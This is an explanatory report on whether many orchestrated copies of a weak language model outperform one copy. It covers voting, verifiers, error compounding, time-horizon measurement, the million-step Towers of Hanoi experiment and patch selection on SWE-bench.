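# Whether many orchestrated copies of a weak AI model form a more capable system

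## The question and the ways to measure an answer

A multi-agent system built from a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) is a set of running copies of that model that work together on one task. The copies may all attempt the same problem, or each may take a piece of it. By the summer of 2025, several commercial products worked this way, including Grok 4 Heavy and Claude Research, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). It has since become routine to run several agents (models that act through software tools) at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers average a daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), though those agents may be working on separate tasks.

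A single copy can be too weak for a job because it makes too many mistakes, can't fit all the material in its context window, or loses track of its plan. More copies are easy to add because they need no new training. But they all share the same training and tend to have the same gaps, so a hundred copies may add little to the opinion of one. Whether the combined system does more than a single copy seems to depend on the task, who supplied the plan and who checked the work.

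The question matters for safety because tests of one model may not show what many copies do together, and some safety arguments rely on single models being weak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a loosely analogous case involving a single model that the company trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

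### The parts of a team

Suppose a company with sixty supplier contracts wants a table of their end dates and a warning wherever two contracts conflict.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Each copy has its own context, which is the text that has gone into the session so far, but all copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. The context window is the limited amount of text an instance can take into account in one session. The sixty contracts, for example, might be too long to fit. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and usually pay by the token.

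The developer then needs a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. Here the scaffold opens the files, passes their text to the model, saves the dates and calls the model again. An instance or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator. An instance that receives one part, such as contracts 1 to 10, is a subagent.

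Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that can be solved separately. In the example, subagents can find the contracts' end dates separately, but finding conflicts is harder because contract 7 may contradict contract 52, and no subagent has both contracts.

Splitting a text across several short contexts may make better use of it than one long context, even when all of it would fit in one window. Epoch AI points out that near-duplicate passages in a long context can confuse a model.

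Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. In the version of Claude Research that Epoch AI examined, Anthropic's engineers had written the division into the prompts, including the subagents' roles and how many to start. When such a team succeeds, it is partly because of the engineers' plan. Epoch AI expected developers to move to end-to-end training, which in this report means training an orchestrator, and sometimes its subagents, on the result of the whole team's work.

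In this report, a model is weak relative to either the task or a named stronger model, so even the best model on the market is weak if the task is long enough.

### Five ways to combine copies

The simplest arrangement is a vote. Five copies read contract 12, and the scaffold keeps the most common end date. Voting works to the extent that the copies fail on different contracts. Their error correlation is the degree to which they fail on the same ones. If all five mistake the signing date for the starting date, the scaffold keeps a wrong end date.

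Selection keeps only one of several attempts. Ten copies might each write a small program that extracts end dates, and a selector, meaning any procedure that picks one attempt out of several, would then choose one. A selector works best with a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model. Here the verifier could be a test that runs each program on twenty contracts whose dates a clerk has already entered. A program that passes on those twenty but fails on the other forty is a false positive, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts.

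In a chain, each copy works on the previous copy's output. For example, one finds the termination clause, the next works out the date from it, and a third enters the date in the table. In a parallel split, six copies each work through ten contracts, and their results are joined at the end.

A hierarchy adds an orchestrator that can change the plan in response to subagents' results, which a fixed split does not allow. If a subagent reports that contract 31 refers to an unread annex, the orchestrator can send another subagent to read it. Subagents may also have subagents of their own.

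Real systems mix these. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), from Google Research, compared a single agent with four kinds of team over 180 configurations. In the first kind, the agents worked in parallel without communicating. In the second, a central orchestrator delegated to workers. In the third, the agents exchanged messages as peers, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with messages between peers.

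### Four gains that are easy to confuse

A team of copies can be better than one copy in at least four respects. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the system's final answer is right. Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts is right. Time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Strategic coherence is keeping to one workable plan over a long task and revising it when the evidence changes.

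Coverage can rise steeply with more attempts while accuracy stays the same. If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts will include at least one correct solution about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Without a verifier, nobody knows which solution is correct, and a vote will usually select the most common wrong answer.

Accuracy on short questions is poor evidence of performance on long tasks, where a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. A long time horizon on well-specified tasks doesn't show whether the system could have chosen a sensible goal or abandoned a failing approach, because the task's writers had already settled much of that.

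Kim and Liu's results show that a finding from one kind of task can fail to hold on another. On financial analysis, where agents can look at revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. They attribute the worse results to communication breaking up the reasoning and using effort the task needed.

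### Three comparisons

Whether the team is "better" also depends on what it is compared with. That can be the same model run once, the same model given a budget equal to the team's, or a stronger model run once. The figures below are invented, but a similar result is quite possible.

| System | Cost per task | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one run | $1 | 50 |
| Team of ten copies of the weak model | $10 | 62 |
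| Weak model, single agent with the team's budget | $10 | 66 |
| Stronger model, one run | $6 | 80 |

The team scores twelve points higher than one run of its own model, which a developer could truthfully announce as a relative improvement of 24%. But it scores four points lower than a single agent that used the same $10 to work longer and recheck its answers. So the gain came from the extra spending, and organising the copies into a team slightly lowered the score. The stronger model scores eighteen points higher than the team and costs less.

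Published results often give only the first line of such a table. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Research's multi-agent setup outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and adds that it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains of such systems to the extra tokens.

Giving the team and the single agent the same budget, in tokens or money, corrects for unequal spending, but the single agent may be unable to use its full budget. Epoch AI argues that models of 2025 lacked the long-context abilities needed to use the team's tokens inside one context. If so, the team's advantage is its ability to use the budget. That advantage is real, but it should shrink as models get better at handling long contexts. A fair test therefore has to let the single agent use its budget sensibly, for example by restarting or keeping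 notes.

A team of copies of a weak model can be useful even if a stronger model outperforms it. Some users have no access to the stronger model, and for the hardest tasks there may be no stronger model to buy.

### How errors compound

The main reason to doubt that weak copies can do long work is arithmetical. Let the per-step error rate, the probability that an instance gets one step of a longer task wrong, be ε. If the steps fail independently and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of getting through n steps is

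(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a per-step error rate ε of 1%, the instance completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. It would need an error rate of about 0.07% to complete the 1,000-step task half the time.

Errors still compound when the work is split in parallel if every part has to be right. If twenty subagents are each independently correct 95% of the time, all twenty are correct in only 36% of cases.

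Catching errors before they do damage changes the result. Suppose a check after every step catches nine wrong results in ten, never rejects a right one, and sends the step back to be redone. The effective error rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and a 1,000-step task now succeeds about 36% of the time. Voting at each step, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, also lowers the error rate. Kim and Liu measured a related quantity, the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. Teams whose agents did not communicate amplified errors 17.2 times. Teams with an orchestrator still amplified them, but only 4.4 times, which Kim and Liu attribute to the orchestrator catching mistakes along the way.

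The formula underestimates agents that notice their own mistakes and go back to correct them, and overestimates agents for which one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong.

### Time horizon and its current level

The usual measure of how far a system gets before errors stop it is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the task's length. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty,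 not how long the agent works, which is typically several times less than the person's time.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short, independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model. Debugging a complex system does count when each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only in light of earlier attempts. A swarm of copies that completes many small jobs has therefore shown high throughput, but its time horizon may be no longer than that of one copy.

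Leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites a report by The Information. The task length is doubling about every 3.6 months, a figure that originates in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave task lengths of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, the latter with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year.

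Exact time-horizon figures deserve little trust. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a team has ten times the horizon of its underlying model, the improvement may therefore be large or fairly small, depending on the model's horizon.

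The required success rate matters even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. The 80% horizon was thus about an eighth of the 50% horizon, while the formula above, which treats tasks as strings of equally risky steps, predicts about a third. Noise in the human times may explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's description of an older model, GPT-5, fits this explanation. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts by identical copies should help mainly with the mixed third.

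On real work the horizons look much shorter. The Rundown AI, citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those inside OpenAI. That multiple is rough because it depends on Naam's conversion from a general capability index. Shorter horizons inside OpenAI are to be expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a researcher's tasks depend on earlier work and have vague aims.

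Strategic coherence has no comparable measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the closest thing in METR's update, a set of tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rates the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

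## A million steps without an error: the Towers of Hanoi experiment

A model instance that makes errors on 1% of steps will almost never get through a million steps without one. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant's AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake, using copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Their system, MAKER, splits the task into single steps, has several copies vote on each step, and discards replies that look confused (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

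### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Researchers at Apple had already used the puzzle to test models that reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues recount that those models did well with up to five or six disks, and Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that they failed completely at about eight. The models seem to fail because they make slips, not because they don't know the method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contained an explicit rule for every move of a ten-disk puzzle.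 Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, along a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors, which are the kind a vote can remove.

In MAKER, each copy makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the copy should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The copy returns its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold puts both into the next prompt. Nothing else carries over, so the prompts don't get longer as the task goes on.

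This is still a nontrivial task for a language model. The position consists of three lists containing twenty numbers in total, and the copy has to write them all out with one number moved. But the task doesn't get harder as the puzzle gets longer. When Meyerson and colleagues sampled steps from puzzles of different sizes, each model's error rate stayed about the same.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

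For each step, MAKER collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match.

Suppose that a copy gives the right answer with probability p and, as a worst case, that all wrong replies agree with each other. The chance that the right answer wins then follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, such as right, wrong, right, right for k = 2. If every vote is switched, the wrong answer wins instead. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, and therefore for the vote as a whole:

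P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For copies that are right 99% of the time, this gives the following results over a million steps.

| Required lead k | Chance that the vote gets a step wrong | Chance of a million right steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
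| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, which is why k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To reach a target probability t of finishing without an error, k has to be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

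According to the formula, even if each copy is wrong one time in ten, requiring a lead of eight votes gives a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

### Why the steps have to be small

When the copies are accurate, it takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average for one answer to lead by k, or slightly more than four for k = 4 and p = 0.99. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to s log s, but the waiting time grows only in proportion to s because the calls for one step can run at the same time.

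The cost can be much higher if each call makes many moves. A call that makes m moves gets all of them right with probability pᵐ, and two wrong calls seldom make the same mistakes. When m is large, most replies therefore match no other reply, and the system spends money on votes that don't help it choose an answer. The cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues includes a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹ for this effect. At p = 0.99, the factor is 1.1 for ten moves per call, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. The calculation assumes that p is the same however many moves each call makes.

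Small steps also make cheap models competitive. Meyerson and colleagues estimated what it would cost to solve the full puzzle with various models at a 95% chance of success. Relatively small models without extended reasoning had error rates on single moves comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models. Even if the expensive models had never erred, a million calls to one of them would have cost more than voting with gpt-4.1-mini. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but its hosting service was less dependable.

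### When more votes make things worse

Everything above depends on the right answer being more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose that on some step a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A single vote gets the step right 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%, because a longer vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

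Voting can pick the right answer even when the copies give it only 40% of the time, provided their wrong answers differ. If three wrong answers each come up 20% of the time, the right answer is twice as likely as any rival, and more votes improve its chance of winning. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct run, because the right answer must be more likely than its strongest rival at every step. If the right answer had a 40% chance at just one step and a single rival had the other 60%, the whole run would have at most a 23% chance of success at k = 3, even if the copies made no errors on the other million steps.

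### The run and its hardest step

With an error rate near one in a thousand, the formula predicts about a 35% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle if an answer must lead by two votes to win, and about 99.9% if it must lead by three. Meyerson and colleagues set the required lead, k, to 3, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes decided most steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each round.

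Beforehand, they checked whether copies tend to fail on the same steps. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This result is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that the copies' errors don't overlap. At an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could detect only a strong overlap.

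The full run did reveal shared errors. If errors had been independent and every step equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Some replies went in circles. At step 539,011, for example, a copy wrongly found three legal moves where the procedure guarantees only one, and went back and forth until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

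MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and samples again, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. Copies erred in about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but far fewer steps then began with two wrong votes. The format check also covered some of the content, because it required each of the twenty disks to appear exactly once in the new position.

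Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt lists each peg from bottom to top, so the list for the third peg began with 14 and ended with 2. Some copies took 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They disagreed about where in the list to write the 13, so their votes were split between two wrong answers, which probably helped the right one. A check of the puzzle's rules would have rejected both wrong answers immediately, but MAKER had no such check and relied on the vote. When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing.

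The researchers could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. They suggested rewording the prompt between votes, so that the same wording doesn't cause every copy to make a mistake.

### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, had asked how a machine could be reliable when its parts are not. One of his schemes builds each part of the machine three times, gives all three the same input and passes their outputs to a component that reports the majority. That component can fail too, with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority component's output is wrong with probability

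η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three signals are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for the possibility that the majority component itself fails.

Von Neumann then considered repeating this process through many stages. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a fixed level, roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small. Components that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half, and the output becomes as uninformative as a coin toss. According to *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009), Hajek and Weller later derived the same limit of 1/6 for components with three inputs.

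Von Neumann's full proof for this scheme required components that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and each further layer of computation tripled the number of components. A calculation 160 layers deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them. He therefore proposed carrying every signal on a bundle of lines and restoring the majority value after each operation. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies this alternation of computing and correcting as the hallmark of his method, and MAKER does the same. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and a failure rate of 0.5% per operation would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle to meet a target of one error every eight hours.

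MAKER needed only a few votes per step, largely because ordinary software counts them and practically never miscounts. The MAKER formula suggests that von Neumann could have met his target with a lead of six votes if he had had a faultless counter. The comparison therefore makes language models look slightly better than they should, because they are the only unreliable component in a system that is otherwise a conventional computer.

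Von Neumann also acknowledged weaknesses in his analysis. When outputs feed back into the same components, a machine can preserve its mistakes instead of cancelling them. He had also assumed that every component had the same constant probability of failure, which he called "an unrealistic assumption" because that probability may vary with the input and between components.

### Checkers Jumping and the step that copies cannot execute

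Failure does vary with the input in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle on which *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach. The board is a row of 2n + 1 squares, with n red pieces at one end, n blue pieces at the other and an empty square between them. The two colours have to change places, and a piece can only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping into it over one piece of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than the million in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

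Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call and applied MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three. They also tested their own method, LEAD. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per colour | Moves | One call per move, no vote | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
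| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

On the Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. Voting can't correct a step that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step is enough to ruin the run. The length of the puzzle matters less than whether it contains such a step. With the larger model GPT-5.2, voting succeeded in 20% of runs at n = 13, 100% at n = 14, 0% at n = 15, 96% at n = 16 and 0% at n = 17.

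When the copies failed, they had usually chosen the right move but written down the new board incorrectly, for example by leaving one piece out of a long row of red pieces. Pushkin and Abbé tested choosing the move and writing down the board separately, with 32 votes on each. The success rate for the whole step was close to the rate for writing down the board alone. A team that votes on isolated steps can't get past a step that its members reliably get wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this limit the "atomic competence barrier".

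MAKER itself might not have failed here. Pushkin and Abbé left red-flagging out of their comparison and doubt that it would catch errors the model makes confidently. But a board with a missing piece has the wrong length, and a program can detect that as easily as MAKER's parser detects a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé also suspect that numbering the pieces would prevent many of these errors. The barrier may therefore be easy to remove in this puzzle, but it would be much harder to remove in a task where nobody can write a program that recognises a bad step.

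LEAD gets past many of the hard steps by making the calls longer again. It first collects separate answers to the single step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, it has copies write out eight moves at a time, some starting from the current position and others from the previous one. It drops any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the disputed move by a vote among the remaining sequences. This works because a step that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy in the middle of one. On its worst step at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when the call began there and every time when it began two steps earlier.

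So the smallest possible step is not always the best one, and p depends on how the work is divided. But LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. Mixing models might also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have largely different hard steps.

### Who made the plan

Every prompt in MAKER contained the full strategy for solving the puzzle, so the copies did not have to work it out. The researchers had also decided in advance what counts as a step and what information passes from one step to the next. They could compute the right answer to every step, which is possible for few real tasks, and this let them measure p, choose the cheapest model and set k before the run began.

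Meyerson and colleagues say they chose to study only execution (carrying out a plan), not insight (producing ideas, plans and strategies). Cognizant likewise describes the result as the flawless execution of "a known plan". The researchers also note that models given no strategy most often propose the one used in the prompts. For this puzzle, the model could therefore probably have produced the strategy that humans supplied.

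A single copy could have solved the puzzle by writing a short program. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models which fail to write out the moves can still produce a Python function that generates them all. Meyerson and colleagues accept the point and reply that they wanted to test execution over many steps, not to obtain the solution. They also claim to have shown a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a problem that a team can solve and a single agent cannot, but because a single agent could write such a program, the claim holds only for agents without tools.

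The experiment also shows less about time horizon than the number of steps suggests. A person making one move a second would need twelve days, but each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so the system never has to remember or reconsider anything from earlier in the run. MAKER made each small step accurate enough to complete the whole sequence without an error. The experiment did not test strategic coherence, because the plan was fixed and correct from the start.

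Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting copies of the model split up a problem themselves, and tested it on multiplying large numbers. One copy proposes a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and to combine their answers, and other copies vote on the proposals. The system repeats this with each part, down to a maximum depth of five. Further copies then solve the smallest parts, combine the results and vote again. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role and enough votes, the success rate reached 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers.

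This goes beyond the Hanoi experiment because no prompt specified how to break up the problem. It is still weak evidence of insight, since schools teach a way to break up long multiplication and the model's training data surely included many descriptions of it. It remains unknown whether copies could find a good way to break up an unfamiliar problem and recognise a bad one by voting.

### Less regular work

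Many tasks do not divide into steps that a copy can get right in isolation. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), these may include open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, and tasks with no criterion for a correct step. Other tasks can be divided, but their parts still constrain each other, like the steps of a proof or the modules of a program.

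*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses tasks of this kind with the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message that arrives with gaps. The paper represents a task as a large set of yes-or-no claims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether all the claims in a small group are true. If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 passes, all three are valid. If it fails and steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, the flaw must be in step 3. A few good checks can thus settle claims on which individual agents reached no verdict.

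In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's model, an agent may abstain, a checker may return no verdict, and a message between two agents may get lost. They use the rates of these three failures and the pattern of connections to derive the share of claims that stay unresolved in a very large network, and a threshold for recovery. They show that the three rates don't reduce to a single level of noise, so a designer has to find out which one limits the system. They also identify small clusters of claims that more rounds of messages can't settle, and show how extra cross-checks remove them.

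The theory assumes that every message that arrives is true. As Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik point out, it doesn't cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures. It can therefore describe a proof checker that times out, but not copies that agree on a misreading, as they did at Hanoi step 10,241 and on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping.

A small experiment on tax decisions included both sorts of fault. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, used 40 invented sales to businesses or consumers, some across borders. Each case required five decisions, on the type of goods, the country whose tax applies, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer rather than the seller must account for the tax. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same and changed only how many workers shared the decisions. One worker making all five decisions got 72% of cases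 right, and five workers making one each got 77%. Two arrangements with numbers of workers in between both got 83%.

With only 40 cases, the differences are not conclusive, but the pattern of mistakes makes sense. The single worker tended to go wrong early, when deciding which country's tax applied, while the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the final decision, which depends on all the others. The Towers of Hanoi has no step like that, because a short prompt can hold everything needed for the next move.

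Santos then introduced faults on purpose. Every arrangement coped with timeouts and with the failure of a shared tool, the kinds of fault that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory covers. When a timeout forced the single worker to start again, it scored 16 percentage points higher than in its undisturbed runs. A single false record in the correct format did much more damage. It lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all in the finely divided ones, probably because a worker that sees only one part of a case has little to check the record against.

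## Many attempts at one task: what a verifier can recover

MAKER could count votes because correct replies to the same step were identical. Correct repairs to a program usually differ, so a scaffold that collects several must choose among them another way. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing well can improve results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, an agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent never sees.

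With one attempt per task, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, it produced at least one correct patch for 79.0%. When copies of the model chose one of the eight patches without seeing the tests, the system solved 76.4%.

### Choosing among eight patches

The eight attempts ran independently. Five critics then read each patch alongside the problem description and voted yes or no on whether it solved the problem without breaking anything else. The scaffold dropped any patch that got no yes votes.

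Comparators judged the remaining patches in pairs. A comparator guessed the cause of the problem from the description alone, listed what each patch changed, and checked whether those changes would remove the cause or affect anything unrelated. It named the better patch or declared a tie only after these steps. Models may favour whichever patch they read first, so the scaffold presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times. The patch with the most wins became the answer.

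A perfect selector would have added 12.0 points to the single attempt's score. This one added 9.4, or 78.3% of the possible gain. However, the single attempt's 67.0% comes from a separate run, and the patches in the pool were right 68.4% of the time on average. Measured from that average, the selector recovered about 75% of the possible gain. The comparators were also copies of GPT-5.4 nano and read the patches without running them, so a weak model recovered most of the gain available from choosing among its own attempts.

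Sunkaraneni and colleagues estimate that the eight attempts cost about $0.90 per task. Comparing each pair once added $0.07 and was enough to reach 75.5%. They also quote a result for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which solved 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The comparison is uncontrolled, because that figure comes from outside the study and the provider settings, caching and budgets differ, but it suggests that eight attempts by a small model plus selection save little money compared with a stronger model.

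### Why the remaining tasks fail

With a chance q of solving a task per attempt, k independent attempts include a correct one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks. If each attempt had a 67% chance of success on every task, eight attempts would cover 99.99% of them. Actual coverage was 79.0%, so the chance of success must vary a great deal between tasks. GPT-5.4 nano solves many tasks nearly every time and others almost never. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon.

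A task can stay unsolved because q is zero, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a blind spot, and then more attempts don't help. It can also stay unsolved because q is small and the system made too few attempts, or because the selector chose a wrong patch when the pool contained a correct one.

The full system failed on 118 tasks. On 105 of them (89%) none of the eight patches was correct, and on the other 13 the selector chose an incorrect patch over a correct one, so better judging could add little. Doubling the attempts to sixteen also helped little, raising coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one task. If q had been 5% on each of the 105 tasks, the extra eight attempts would have solved about 35 of them. The true values must be far lower, though not necessarily zero. A q of 0.1% on all 105 would also have produced about one new solution, so the result is consistent with either blind spots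 or very rare successes.

Other models can solve most of these tasks. All but 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been solved by at least one of 175 agent systems that developers had submitted, according to Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), so other systems have solved at least 79 of the 105. But the gain from mixing models is limited because they tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing two small models' attempts at a set of mathematics problems would add 5 points if the failures of the two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

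### Mathematics, formal proofs and harmful selection

Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models on other kinds of task.

| Task and model | Attempts | One attempt | After selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems from MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| School word problems (GSM-Plus), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 49.1% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Formal proofs (miniF2F-hard), Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5 | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

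The mathematics results are the strongest in the study. The selector recovered 85% of the possible gain on MATH and 77% on GSM-Plus, while a plain majority vote reached only 58.6% and 66.9% accuracy. The judge, another small model called Qwen3-1.7B, used 98% of all tokens, many times more than the attempts themselves.

On formal proofs, the selector had to judge by reading, without the results from Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The selector's gain of 5.5 points on 164 problems may be due to chance (p = 0.064). Selecting with Lean's results would have identified every correct proof and scored the full 32.3%.

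The judges were also unnecessary on Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks, because an ordinary program could check the plans exactly. Selection by critics and comparators raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but the program reached the same 99.0% with about a sixth of the tokens.

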